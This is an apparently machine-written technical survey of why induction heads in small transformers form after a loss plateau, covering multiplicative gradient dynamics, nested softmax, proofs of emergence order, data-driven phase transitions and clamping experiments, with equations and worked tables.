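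That point is a saddle point, a flat point from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Close to it, the loss is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2} - ab$, which falls if the factors move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they move with opposite signs. A network with small initial weights starts near a saddle point. Two equal factors then grow exponentially, taking 2.3 units of time to go from 0.01 to 0.1. Their product is still only 0.01 by then, and the loss has fallen from 0.4999 to 0.4901.

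Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived these equations for networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear functions. When the factors are equal, their product $u$ grows at the rate $2u(1-u)$, which gives an S-shaped curve. The time it takes to go from $u_0$ to $u$ is

$$t = \frac{1}{2} \ln \frac{u\,(1 - u_0)}{u_0\,(1 - u)}$$

The times in the following table are this text's own calculation from the equations, not measurements of a network.

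| Starting values | Time to half the target | Time from 10% to 90% of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Two factors at 0.01 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Two factors at 0.001 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| One factor fixed at 1, the other at 0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Three factors at 0.01 | 99 | 2.0 |

Fixing one factor at 1 removes the plateau, but the rise from 10% to 90% takes just as long. The product of two free factors never grows faster than 0.5 per unit of time, while the single free factor starts out growing at almost 1 per unit of time. Multiplication therefore makes the rise look abrupt by adding a long wait before it, not by speeding it up.

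The wait before learning speeds up depends heavily on the number of factors. With three factors at 0.01, the other two scale each factor's gradient by 0.0001. Making the starting values ten times smaller adds only 2.3 units of time when there are two factors, but makes the wait about ten times as long when there are three.

Stronger patterns are also learned faster. Saxe and colleagues show that the learning time is inversely proportional to the strength of the relationship between input and output. In *Position*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) call the mutual scaling of layers the "dynamical feedback principle" and add the size of the input signal as a factor in the learning time. If a pattern provides a tenth of the signal because it is ten times rarer, the wait and the rise both take ten times as long. When a network has several patterns to learn, it can finish learning the stronger ones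 before it has visibly started on the weaker ones, and the loss then falls in steps.

Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris applied this reasoning to attention heads in 2022, arguing that a head performs well only if its query, key, value and output matrices are all close to suitable values. They argued that such "multi-component" tasks produce S-shaped loss curves because the parts strengthen one another's gradients as they improve, which speeds up learning. Their simulated head had no softmax and used an artificial loss, so it illustrates the argument but doesn't test it on a transformer. They also found that the plateau disappeared when the target matrix used every available dimension, because random starting weights then already overlap with it.

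### No part is finished and waiting

In the two-number model, the factors grow together throughout. When the product of two equal factors is at 1% of the target, each factor is at 0.1. When the product reaches 10%, each is at 0.32. Neither reaches its final value during the plateau.

In the earlier example of completion, by contrast, $p$ and $c$ were at 0.9, $m$ was at 0.05, and the product was 0.04. If these numbers followed the same equations, $m$, the last part, would have a strong gradient of about 0.78, and the product would reach half its target after about 0.7 units of time. A network could pass through such a state but couldn't stay there for long. With a low learning rate for the last part, the loss would fall slowly but start falling at once, so there still wouldn't be a plateau. Completion can explain a long plateau only if something else holds back the last part, such as a penalty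 on its weights or a nonlinearity that keeps its early gradient small.

The model also shows why measurements of individual parts can look smoother than the loss. With three equal factors, each takes about 9.5 units of time to go from 0.1 to 0.9, while their product does so in 2.0. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, notes more generally that a sharp transition in loss or accuracy does not imply an abrupt change in any component. A head's score can therefore rise gradually during the plateau even if the parts are growing together.

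### Unequal starting values

Real parts are unlikely to start out equally strong. In the two-factor model, the difference $a^2 - b^2$ stays constant throughout training, as Saxe and colleagues show. If $a$ starts at 0.1 and $b$ at 0.001, their product is the same as when both start at 0.01, but it reaches half its target at about 3.0 instead of 4.6. Most of the early change is in the weaker factor, because its gradient is proportional to the stronger one. After one unit of time, $b$ has risen to 0.12 and $a$ to only 0.15. When the product reaches one half, they are nearly equal, at 0.70 and 0.71.

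A head start for one part therefore shortens the plateau for the whole circuit, but that part doesn't finish early unless the head start is very large. A moderate head start could explain why Hoogland and colleagues saw attention to the preceding token rise first, although the previous-token heads may have kept improving for other reasons.

A very large head start removes the plateau. If $a$ starts at 1 and $b$ at 0.01, and both are free to change, the product reaches one half after about 0.6 units of time. Nam and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which one layer is so much larger than the other that it hardly changes and only the smaller layer learns. The curve is then exponential, as in a model with one layer, instead of S-shaped.

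The wait is longer when the two factors start with opposite signs. With $a$ at 0.02 and $b$ at −0.01, the negative factor has to cross zero first, and the product reaches one half at about time 5.3. If the two are exactly equal and opposite, both shrink toward zero and the jump never happens. Random starting weights rarely cancel exactly, but their alignment still affects when the jump happens, so runs that differ only in their starting weights can jump at different times.

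### From two numbers to attention

The model leaves out a lot that matters in a transformer. For example, its factors are useful only in their product, whereas copying and attention to the preceding token can each help predict text without an induction circuit. If this strengthens one of them, the others get a larger gradient. The length of the plateau then depends partly on how quickly the network learns these other ways of predicting text.

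The factors are also interchangeable, unlike the weights of an attention head. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyzes a simplified attention model that starts with small weights. In the first stage of training, the query and key matrices stay near their starting size because their gradient vanishes to first order at zero, while the other weights quickly settle into a simple pattern. Attention therefore develops only after the rest of the model. Plateaus of this kind, in which training passes from one saddle point to the next, are well understood in linear networks, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that their connection to specialized attention heads in realistic transformers is not yet fully established.

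Another complication is that language models usually train with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of its gradient. In the two-number model this would remove most of the wait, because even a tiny steady gradient would produce full-sized steps. But real gradients vary from batch to batch, and if that variation is much larger than the useful signal, the signal can remain small after the division. In simulations with Adam, Jermyn and Shlegeris found mostly the same behaviour as with plain gradient descent, and the plateau returned in the most complex case. It seems reasonable to expect the effect to occur in language models too, but the times in the table cannot be converted into training steps for them.

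### A classification task that needs an induction head

Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, made a more direct connection. He trained a small transformer until it formed an induction head, then reduced the head to a few parameters. The task uses vectors of random numbers instead of words. In the standard version, the network receives eight items, each followed by its label, and must then predict the label of a ninth. Items come from many classes, each with one of 32 labels, and items of the same class closely resemble one another.

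The network can solve the task by memorizing the label of each class, which is in-weights learning. It can also find the earlier item of the same class as the ninth and copy the label after it, as an induction head does. To tell the two apart, Reddy tested the network on new classes with randomly assigned labels, where memorized labels don't help. For the experiments on the abrupt transition, the training data also included such sequences, and the input always contained an item of the right class.

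The transformer had two attention layers with one head each and no MLP layers between them. A separate three-layer classifier turned the final vector into label probabilities. Accuracy on new classes rose slowly, then jumped to 100%. Before the jump, the first-layer head spread its attention evenly and the second-layer head showed no clear pattern. Afterwards, the first attended to the preceding token and the second to the correct label.

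Reddy followed four progress measures through training, each averaged over 1,000 test sequences.

| Progress measure | When it rose |
|---|---|
| First-layer attention to the preceding token | At the jump |
| Second-layer attention from the ninth item to the correct label | At the jump |
| Second-layer attention from the ninth item to all the labels in the input | During the slow phase |
| Probability that the network predicts a label that is in the input | During the slow phase |

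The last two measures explain the slow phase. A network that guesses at random among all 32 labels is right about 3% of the time, but one that has learned to guess only among the eight labels in the input is right 12.5% of the time. So the network learns a crude way of using context before it has an induction head. Similarly, heads in the one-layer language models that Elhage and colleagues studied copy earlier tokens regardless of what preceded them.

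When Reddy aligned six runs by when accuracy crossed 50%, the four measures followed almost the same course in each. Attention to the preceding token and attention to the correct label rose together, as joint growth would predict. But attention to the correct label depends on attention to the preceding token, as a prefix-matching score does, so the two could also rise together if the match operation was already in place.

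### The induction head with three parameters

To find out which of these changes the jump requires, Reddy replaced the two attention layers with a model that has three adjustable numbers. The first, $\beta_1$, sets how strongly each token in the first layer attends to the preceding token. The second, $\alpha$, sets how strongly the ninth item in the second layer attends to positions where the first layer has written matching content. The third, $\beta_2$, gives all label positions the same advantage, whatever their content. Reddy kept the classifier as a full network and trained all the parts together.

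This model went through nearly the same sequence of changes as the transformer, including the jump, although the jump came sooner and the slow phase was shorter. Reddy then fixed $\beta_2$ at zero, so that the ninth item could no longer favor labels in general. The jump remained, so the network doesn't need a general preference for labels before it can form the induction head. The resulting two-parameter model also reproduced how the training data affected whether the transformer used in-context or in-weights learning.

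Guessing among the labels in the input mattered more. Reddy removed the benefit of this strategy by using only eight labels and including all of them in every sequence. Only two of six runs of the small model then found the induction solution, while the other four slowly settled into a worse one. Without the intermediate strategy, the network had little to guide it toward the circuit.

To explain this, Reddy simplified the classifier as well, and described it with one number, $\xi$, which measures how much more strongly the classifier responds to a label's own vector than to those of other labels. For $N$ item-label pairs and $M$ possible labels, the loss becomes

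$$L = \ln\!\left(1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (M-N)e^{-z'}\right)$$

where

$$z = \frac{e^y - 1}{e^y + 2N}\,\xi, \qquad z' = \frac{e^y}{e^y + 2N}\,\xi, \qquad y = \alpha\,\frac{e^{\beta_1}}{e^{\beta_1} + N}$$

The fraction in the expression for $y$ is the share of first-layer attention that goes to the preceding token. Multiplying this share by $\alpha$ gives the second-layer score of the correct label. Softmax turns this score into attention, and $\xi$ determines how well the classifier can use the attention's output. $z$ separates the correct label from the other labels in the input, and $z'$ separates it from labels absent from the input.

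With all three parameters at zero, the loss is the natural logarithm of 32, or 3.47. If $\xi$ grows while $y$ stays at zero, only $z'$ increases, and the loss approaches the logarithm of 8, or 2.08, which is the loss of a network that guesses evenly among the eight labels in the input. As in the two-number model, a later step scales the gradient of an earlier one, so $\alpha$ has no effect on the loss while $\xi$ is zero, and $\beta_1$ has no effect while $\alpha$ is zero.

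Reddy attributes the sharpness of the jump to the exponentials in this chain, calling them "nested logits". As an earlier example showed, softmax alone can turn a steady rise in a score into a sudden rise in attention. Putting one such function inside another makes the loss drop abruptly. The slow growth of $\xi$ brings the model to the start of this drop, and then $\alpha$ and $\beta_1$ rise rapidly.

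The explanation therefore combines two effects. The parameters scale one another's gradients, and softmax makes the response steeper over part of its range. The two-number model shows that the first effect is enough to produce a plateau, but Reddy's experiments don't separate the two. Multiplication may account for most of the plateau and softmax for much of the steepness.

The simplified loss also explains the runs that failed. At the starting point, the gradient of $\xi$ is proportional to $M - N$, the number of labels missing from the input. If no labels are missing, this gradient is zero too, and the model starts on a saddle point. It can descend to either the induction solution or the inferior one, and small random differences decide which. Reddy tested this prediction in the full transformer, which reliably learned the in-context solution when some labels were missing from the input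 but not when all were present. This is the most convincing check on the model because it tests the effect of changing the task, not just the shape of a curve.

The checks leave some parts of the circuit untested. In the three-parameter model, the first layer already writes into a separate subspace that the second layer can read, and the second layer already copies what it attends to. A real transformer has to learn both. The model therefore shows that the jump can occur even when these parts are in place from the start, but it can't show whether a transformer that has to learn them does so late. Reddy also cautions that larger models may use other mechanisms. Some language models use the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding, which could align the output with the tokens from the start and make the slow phase unnecessary.

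Reddy's result involves both completion and joint growth. The classifier learns to use the labels first, as a separately learned part would, but this already raises accuracy. That early improvement starts the rapid growth of the two attention parameters, as each comes to depend on the other.

### Sudden switches in people and gated networks

The multiplicative mechanism also appears in a comparison between networks and people. In *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024) had 99 people and 99 very small networks make the same kind of decision. The people saw clouds of moving colored dots and learned from feedback which of two keys to press. At first, only the direction of motion predicted the correct key, and on the hardest trials so few dots moved together that people were right only about 60% of the time. Partway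 through, color also began to predict the correct key, but nobody told the participants.

Anyone who noticed that color had become useful could answer the hard trials easily, so a jump in accuracy on those trials revealed a switch to color. Löwe and colleagues fitted an S-curve to each participant's accuracy and counted a switch as abrupt if the curve was steeper than any in a control group for whom color never became useful. By this standard, 49 of the 99 people switched abruptly, after 130 trials on average. Of these, 39 reported having used color.

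Each network had one input for motion and one for color, and it multiplied each input by two learned numbers, a weight $w$ and a gate $g$. The strength of the color input was $g_c w_c$, the same kind of product as $ab$. Training included random noise in each update and a penalty that pulled the gates toward zero. The motion inputs were adjusted so that each network initially performed like one of the people. Of the 99 networks, 46 switched abruptly, after 175 trials on average. A network was not especially likely to switch if the person it was paired with had switched, so the networks' switching resembled the people's only at the group level.

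Before color became useful, the color weights averaged 1.2 in the networks that would later switch and 0.4 in the rest, while the color gates in both groups were close to zero. Noise had produced these weights, and the closed gates kept them from affecting any decision. Löwe and colleagues call this "silent knowledge". When they gave a new set of 99 networks the average weights of the networks that had switched, the share that switched rose from 46.5% to 70.7%. With no noise in the updates, no network switched.

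The penalty explains why a large weight could remain unused. By the equations of Löwe and colleagues, and leaving the noise aside, a gate near zero opens only if

$$w_c \, x_c \, e > \lambda$$

where $x_c$ is the size of the color input (0.22 on average), $e$ is the error that remains and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty (0.07). A weight of 1.2 satisfies this condition once the error exceeds about 0.27, while a weight of 0.4 needs an error of about 0.8. Once the gate begins to open, the weight and the gate strengthen each other, as the two factors do in the product model.

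The resemblance is therefore close during the rise but weaker during the plateau. In the product model, both factors start small, and each grows slowly because the other is weak. In the gated networks, one factor may already be large while a penalty holds the other near zero. This is closer to completion, and it shows that one part can be ready in advance if something actively suppresses the other. Networks with no penalty, or with one that weakens as the gate approaches zero, generally switched sooner and didn't reproduce the wide spread of delays or the split between those that switched and those that didn't. Weight decay in language models usually weakens in this way too, so there is little reason to assume that the same suppression causes the induction plateau. Color was also useless until it became predictive, whereas an induction circuit can be useful for repeated sequences in text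 from the start of training.

The agreement with human behaviour doesn't establish that people and networks use the same mechanism. The human sample was also selective, since Löwe and colleagues excluded 96 people who hadn't learned the motion task well enough. But the networks switched abruptly even though they have no separate process for restructuring a problem and followed the same gradual learning rule throughout. A sudden change in performance is therefore not in itself evidence of reorganisation. Something like displacement did follow in the networks that switched, though. Their average motion gate fell from 0.5 to 0.2 by the end of training, as they came to rely more on colour and less on motion.

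## In which order gradient descent learns the parts

Reddy chose the three parameters of his small model by hand, so its behaviour could have depended on that choice. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) started from a network with thousands of weights and proved that training uses only a few combinations of them. The three combinations that matter correspond to Reddy's three parameters. They could then prove the order in which the three grow, an order that several earlier proofs had fixed in advance.

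### A task with nothing to memorize

The task resembles Reddy's. The network receives $N$ items, each followed by its label, and then must output the label of the item repeated at the end. Here the pairings are new in every sequence, so memorizing them doesn't help.

Muşat and colleagues first trained a fairly standard transformer on this task. It had two attention layers with one head each, and no MLP layers. After 300 training steps, its weights had a simple structure that implemented the standard induction circuit.

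They simplified the network further for the proofs. An ordinary transformer adds each head's output to the residual stream, but theirs appends it, so the vector at each position doubles in length with every layer. Later layers can therefore always separate the original input from what a head retrieved. They also merged the query and key matrices into a single matrix and removed the value and output matrices. If items and labels are vectors of $D$ numbers, the network has $28D^2$ weights, or 28,672 for $D = 32$.

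The items, labels and positions in this version are random vectors, redrawn for every sequence, so the first layer can't learn to attend to a fixed place. Each item carries its pair's position vector, and the label carries the same vector with its two halves swapped. The swap is the same in every sequence, so the first layer can learn to connect a label with its item.

### From thousands of weights to three

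The first theorem relies on symmetry. If the data have no preferred direction, rotating all the items and labels in the same way produces sequences exactly as likely as the originals, so the average gradient has to stay the same. It must therefore be a multiple of the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, because no other matrices stay the same under every rotation. For positions, the fixed swap of halves allows one more kind of matrix.

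A network whose weights are all zero already has this structure, and every step of gradient descent preserves it. However large $D$ and $N$ are, training can change only 19 numbers, of which 3 are in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output layer. The proof assumes that all weights start at exactly zero, that the data have no preferred direction, and that each step uses the gradient averaged over all possible sequences. Muşat and colleagues also trained the network with stochastic gradient descent on random batches of 512 sequences, and found the predicted structure in the weights.

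In these training runs, only three of the 19 numbers became large:

- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it, as a previous-token head would.
- $\beta$ makes the query attend to positions where the first layer has retrieved the same item, which is the match operation.
- $\gamma$ sends the label found there to the output, which is the copy operation.

Muşat and colleagues then trained the network again with the other 16 numbers held at zero. The three remaining numbers and the loss followed almost the same curves as before, only slightly earlier. So in this task the circuit forms from scratch and doesn't need another mechanism to develop first. This is evidence against reorganisation here, but training on this task puts little pressure on a network to develop another solution that the circuit would have to replace.

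### How each part creates the gradient for the next

The second theorem concerns timing and needs stronger assumptions. Only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ can change, and all three start at zero. The input vectors have length one and are at right angles to one another. The query always repeats the last item. Positions can't attend to themselves, which is unusual but simplifies the algebra. Training is continuous, as if the steps were infinitely small.

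Two shares of attention then determine the loss. Let $a$ be the share of the last label's first-layer attention that goes to its own item, and $w$ the share of the query's second-layer attention that goes to the correct label:

$$a = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha} + 2N - 2}, \qquad s = e^{\beta a}, \qquad w = \frac{s}{s + 2N - 1}$$

The squared error is

$$L = \gamma^2\, \frac{s^2 + 2N - 1}{(s + 2N - 1)^2} - 2\gamma w + 1$$

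At the start, the second layer attends evenly to all $2N$ positions, so it returns the average of all items and labels. The correct label has a weight of $1/(2N)$ in this average. Outputting the average therefore gives a slightly lower loss than outputting nothing, so $\gamma$ has a gradient even though neither attention layer has learned anything. This gradient is initially $1/N$, which shrinks as the context gets longer because the correct label is more diluted. While attention stays even, $\gamma$ approaches 1 and the loss falls only to $1 - 1/(2N)$.

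Once $\gamma$ is positive, attending more to the correct label reduces the loss. The second layer has to find that label before the first layer has learned to retrieve items, but even an untrained first layer passes on a weak signal. With even attention, the last label receives the average of the $2N - 1$ positions before it, and one of these is its own item. No earlier position has any trace of that item, because positions can't attend to later ones. A small positive $\beta$ therefore gives the correct label a slightly higher score than every other position. Both the signal and the gain from using it are of order $1/N$, so $\beta$ grows at a rate of order $1/N^2$.

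If the query could repeat any item, the signal would be less clean, because every position after the item would have some of it in its average. The item's own label would still have the most, since it is the first of these positions and averages over the fewest.

As long as $\beta$ is zero, a clearer signal from the first layer has no effect on the output, so $\alpha$ has no gradient. When $\beta$ grows, so does the benefit of retrieving the item cleanly. The equations of Muşat and colleagues give the exact relationship:

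$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = \beta\, \frac{2N-2}{e^{\alpha} + 2N - 2}\, \frac{d\beta}{dt}$$

The fraction is less than 1, so $\alpha$ grows more slowly than $\beta$ at least until $\beta$ reaches 1.

Muşat and colleagues count a parameter as emerged when it reaches one half. They prove that $\gamma$ always emerges first, then $\beta$, then $\alpha$. The time to emerge is proportional to $N$ for $\gamma$ and to $N^2$ for $\beta$ and $\alpha$, up to constant factors. Doubling a long context therefore roughly doubles the time the output weight takes to emerge and quadruples the time for the rest of the circuit.

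### The loss drops well after the last part emerges

A threshold of one half is convenient for a proof but doesn't mark the jump. The approximate values below are not in the paper and come from solving the equations numerically for 16 pairs.

| Time | Event | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | $\alpha$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | $\gamma$ reaches one half | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| 260 | $\beta$ reaches one half | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.97 |
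| 450 | $\alpha$ reaches one half | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| 616 | Loss falls below 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 0.90 |
| 628 | Loss falls below 0.1 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.10 |

By Muşat and colleagues' definition, the induction head has emerged at time 450, when the loss is still 0.97. Most of the drop in loss comes about 170 time units later and lasts only about 12 units, or 2% of the time up to that point.

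As in Reddy's model, the drop is steep because the parameters scale one another's gradients and softmax puts $\alpha$ inside an exponential. While the loss is still flat and the context is long, $\alpha$ is close to $\beta^2/2$, and $\beta$ grows at approximately

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{e^{\beta^2/2}}{2N^2}$$

The growth rate rises faster than exponentially with $\beta$. In this approximation, $\beta$ would become infinite at about $2.5N^2$, roughly where the drop occurs. In the full equations, growth slows once the query attends mostly to the correct label.

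Muşat and colleagues say that $\alpha$ emerges quickly once the other two parts are in place. The table supports this for $\alpha$'s later growth but not for its rise to one half, which it reaches almost 200 units after $\beta$ does. Their proof outline also gives a different rate for this stage than the full proof in the appendix, where $\alpha$ grows at a rate of at least order $1/N^2$, the same order as for $\beta$.

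They tested the timing only in the model with three trainable numbers, where it followed the predicted quadratic curve as $N$ increased. For this test they lowered the threshold for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.1 to separate them more clearly. The tests of the weight structure let all the weights change, used random vectors instead of ones exactly at right angles, and let the query repeat any item. So there is good evidence that the same three numbers account for the circuit in this less restricted network, but much less evidence that the quadratic law applies there.

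### Proofs that fix the order in advance

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) had already found the same order in a different task. They generated sequences of characters from the statistics of Shakespeare's text, except that certain trigger characters each kept one successor throughout a sequence. These successors changed from one sequence to the next, so the model had to look them up in the context. For all other characters, it could rely on pairs stored in its weights.

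Bietti and colleagues use a simplified transformer in which the random embeddings and several other matrices are frozen. To form the circuit, it has to learn three matrices, one for attending to the preceding token, one for matching and one for output. Each works as an associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors so that multiplying the matrix by one vector in a pair returns the other. The stored pairs barely interfere because random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles. Treating the matrices as memories also lets the researchers measure each part separately, by checking how many of the right pairs its matrix has stored.

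Three gradient steps, one on each matrix, are provably enough to form the circuit in a simplified task with a single trigger and evenly distributed characters. The proof updates the output matrix first, then the one for matching, then the one for attention to the preceding token. Because this order is fixed in advance, the proof doesn't show that a network would follow it if all three matrices could change at once.

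Experiments by Bietti and colleagues provide better evidence for the order. They froze some of the matrices for the first 300 training steps and trained the others only on predictions that require the circuit. Training the two attention matrices had no effect until the output matrix had learned. The output matrix could learn the right pairs by itself while attention was still spread evenly, although the predictions remained poor. This is also the first step in the theorem of Muşat and colleagues, and it works in both cases because the correct successor is always somewhere in the context.

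The order in which the two attention matrices were learned was less strict. The second layer learned matching more easily with the first layer frozen than the first layer learned its part with the second frozen, but training both together seemed to work better than either order. Bietti and colleagues suggest that feedback between the layers may help both learn. The first layer learned to attend to the preceding token much sooner at early positions than at late ones, probably because the first occurrence of a trigger usually comes early in the sequence.

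Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) proved in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* that a network can also learn the two attention layers in the opposite order. In the relevant version of their task, each token depends on the one before it, with probabilities that change with every sequence. The network has to estimate these probabilities from the context by averaging over the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

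Nichani and colleagues fix the output and train only the first layer, then only the second. The second layer starts with a small amount of matching, $\beta_0$, because the first layer's gradient is proportional to $\beta_0$ and would otherwise be zero. The gradient for attending to an earlier token depends on how much information that token carries about the current one. Tokens further back affect the current token only through the preceding one, so they can't carry more information about the current token than the preceding one does. Attention to the preceding token therefore grows fastest, until the first layer attends almost exclusively to it.

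The loss can hardly fall during this first stage, because with so little matching the second layer still attends almost evenly. Training the second layer then brings the loss close to its minimum. This is conjunctive completion, but only because the training procedure keeps the second layer fixed during the first stage. In the equations of Muşat and colleagues, a small head start for matching would not reverse the order if both layers trained together, because $\alpha$ would still grow more slowly than $\beta$ at first.

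*Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) extended this kind of analysis to tokens that depend on several earlier ones. Its network has several first-layer heads and a feed-forward layer that selects which of the retrieved tokens matter. The network learns in three phases. First the feed-forward layer learns which tokens to select, then each first-layer head concentrates on one of them, and finally the second layer learns to match more sharply. With only one relevant earlier token, the result reduces to that of Nichani and colleagues.

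Muşat and colleagues group this paper with *How Transformers Implement Induction Heads* (2024), by Mingze Wang and colleagues, as studies of staged, layer-by-layer dynamics. Both support the idea that the circuit can form in stages. But the stages show the order in which gradient descent would naturally learn the parts only if all the parts are free to change throughout training, so neither paper is a strong reason to expect first-layer attention to come before matching in unrestricted training.

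| Result | Order | Where the order comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Muşat and colleagues, timing theorem | Output, matching, preceding token | Derived, with all three parameters free to change |
| Bietti and colleagues, theorem | Output, matching, preceding token | Built into the sequence of gradient steps |
| Bietti and colleagues, freezing experiments | Output first, then matching more easily than preceding token | Observed, by comparing different orders |
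| Nichani and colleagues | Preceding token, matching | Built into two training stages, with the output fixed |
| Chen and colleagues | Selection, first-layer attention, matching | Staged analysis, layer by layer |

These results are all consistent with the same dependence between the layers. The first layer can learn only if there is already some matching, and matching can develop only if the first layer passes on some information. Nichani and colleagues build in a little matching at the start, while Muşat and colleagues rely on the small amount of information in an untrained average.

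### A transition in the amount of data

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) present a theory of a different kind of jump. They study only the part of the circuit that copies the preceding token into the current position. They train a network with one attention layer to output the preceding token at every position. The first layer of an induction circuit is not trained directly on this task, and its output is useful only if a later layer uses it.

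Lavie and colleagues use Bayesian statistics to find which attention pattern is most probable given $P$ training sequences and a prior preference for small weights. They don't follow the network through training. The two competing patterns are even attention over the whole sequence and attention to only the preceding token. The prior favors even attention because it requires no differences between attention scores, while the data favor attention to the preceding token, more strongly as $P$ increases.

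With softmax, both patterns can be locally stable for the same amount of data, like two valleys in a landscape. Adding data deepens the copying valley until it is lower than the other, and the most probable pattern switches abruptly to copying. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition. In the main example it occurs at about 300 training sequences, and the threshold grows roughly as $L \ln^2 L$ with the sequence length $L$.

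The change is different in linear attention, which leaves out softmax. The network ignores the context until a fairly small $P$, where it begins to attend evenly to all positions. The strength of this attention rises continuously from zero (a second-order transition). As $P$ increases further, the network gradually shifts from even attention to copying, without another threshold. The form of attention therefore determines how abrupt the change is, while sequence length, the number of different tokens and the strength of the prior help determine how much data it takes.

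Networks trained with Adam agreed closely with these predictions. But each point on the resulting curve is a separate network trained on a different amount of data, so the curve does not show how one network learns over time. Lavie and colleagues conclude that a first-order transition gives no warning before copying appears. This follows when comparing finished networks as the dataset grows, but not when measuring a single network during training. In the equations of Muşat and colleagues, both attention parameters grow measurably throughout the plateau.

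Lavie and colleagues also point out that the scaling of formation time with context length can't establish a true phase transition, since a smooth crossover could scale in the same way. This applies to the quadratic law above, where every quantity changes continuously in time and the drop is just very steep. They also find that softmax can make the onset of a single part abrupt, even when no other part has to form first. So an abrupt change in a previous-token head is not by itself evidence that the rest of the circuit has just become available.

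### What comes first depends on what is useful alone

Muşat and colleagues derived a different order from the one Hoogland and colleagues observed in a small language model, where attention to the preceding token rose before prefix matching. Part of the difference is in how matching was measured, since $\beta$, unlike a prefix-matching score, measures it directly in the weights. The tasks also differ. Attention to the preceding token can be useful in ordinary text before the circuit exists, but in the item-label task only the output weight is immediately useful. The theorem therefore doesn't predict which part will come first in a language model. In the item-label task, training starts with the part that lowers the loss without the others, and the same may be true in language models.

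A fixed order might seem to settle the matter in favor of completion. The output weight is close to 1 after less than a tenth of the plateau, and the final growth of first-layer attention is fast because the other two parts are already there. But completion, as defined earlier, also requires the model to learn the parts separately, and here it can't. If $\beta$ or $\gamma$ stayed at zero, $\alpha$ would never change at all. Matching and first-layer attention are even more closely linked, because integrating the relationship between their growth rates gives

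$$\frac{\beta^2}{2} = \alpha + \frac{e^{\alpha} - 1}{2N - 2}$$

at every moment of training. Neither can get ahead of the other by more than this equation allows. One emerges before the other only in the sense that it crosses one half sooner, and both are still far from their later values when the loss begins to fall. Even the output weight changes again during the drop, rising to more than twice its plateau value, because a larger output makes up for attention that is still spread over many positions.

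So the output weight mostly fits completion, while the two attention parameters fit joint growth. The same equations predict that setting $\gamma$ to 1 from the start would save only about $N$ units of time out of roughly $2.5N^2$. Starting with perfect first-layer attention, the last part to emerge, would raise the initial growth rate of $\beta$ for a given $\gamma$ by a factor of about $2N$, as joint growth predicts. The whole circuit would then form in a time proportional to $N$ instead of $N^2$.

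## Supplying parts of the circuit during training

If the parts of the induction circuit slow one another's learning, a network given one working part should learn the rest more easily. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by training the same small transformer several times, each time with a different part of the circuit working perfectly from the first step, and comparing the loss curves.

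### A task that only the context can solve

The task is a smaller version of Reddy's. The network receives two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image that shows one of the two characters again. It has to output that character's label. The images come from Omniglot, a standard collection of about 1,600 characters. A separate, fixed image-recognition network turns each image into a vector. Most of the experiments use 50 characters, one image of each, and five labels. The labels are reshuffled for every sequence, so memorizing them doesn't help.

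The transformer has two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLP layers. Guessing randomly among the five labels would give 20% accuracy. The network soon reaches 50% and stays there for a while, with a loss of 0.69, because it has learned to give equal probability to the two labels in the sequence. Then the loss drops to almost zero and accuracy rises to 99.99%. The trained network also does well on 100 characters it has never seen and on pairs of labels that never appeared together in training, so it has learned a general operation.

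During the drop, the second-layer heads begin to attend more to the correct label than to the incorrect one. Singh and colleagues call the difference between these two shares of attention a head's induction strength. All eight heads gain some induction strength, and Head 3 is the first to do so and the strongest.

First-layer heads also affect the output directly, without going through the second layer. Cutting this direct route raises the loss before the drop, but at the end of training it lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The early guessing therefore relied partly on the direct contribution of first-layer heads, perhaps through skip-trigrams, and the induction circuit made that contribution unnecessary. This is a mild form of displacement, but it doesn't show that the early solution delayed the circuit.

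### Clamping compared with progress measures

When a progress measure rises just before the loss falls in an ordinary training run, the part it tracks may have caused the fall, or something else may have caused both. Removing a head from a snapshot shows what the network relies on at that moment, but not how the head's growth affected the other parts.

Clamping changes the course of training, so if the rest of the network then learns differently, the clamped part must be the cause. Singh and colleagues compare the method to optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control selected neurons.

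A simpler method would be to copy a part's weights from a trained network and freeze them. Singh and colleagues tried this with the first layer and found that it can give misleading results. They trained three networks from different random starting weights, then combined each trained first layer with a second layer set to the first network's starting weights. This second layer learned much faster with the first layer from its own network than with either of the other two, although all three first layers had formed previous-token heads.

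This is probably because a first layer can write the preceding token into many different subspaces of the residual stream, and the second layer has to learn to read from the right one. Supplying one trained part of the circuit may therefore help little if the other part doesn't match it. To avoid this problem, Singh and colleagues clamped activations instead of weights in their main experiments.

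### Five computations

Singh and colleagues divide the work of the circuit into five steps:

1. A first-layer head attends to the preceding token.
2. The same head copies that token's identity into the current position.
3. A second-layer head reads its queries, keys and values from the right subspaces.
4. It matches its query with the key that encodes the same item.
5. It copies the label it attends to into the output.

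Step 3 is part of both matching, which reads queries and keys, and copying, which reads values. To keep the comparison simple, the clamping experiments leave only Head 3 active in the second layer, which is enough to produce a plateau and a drop.

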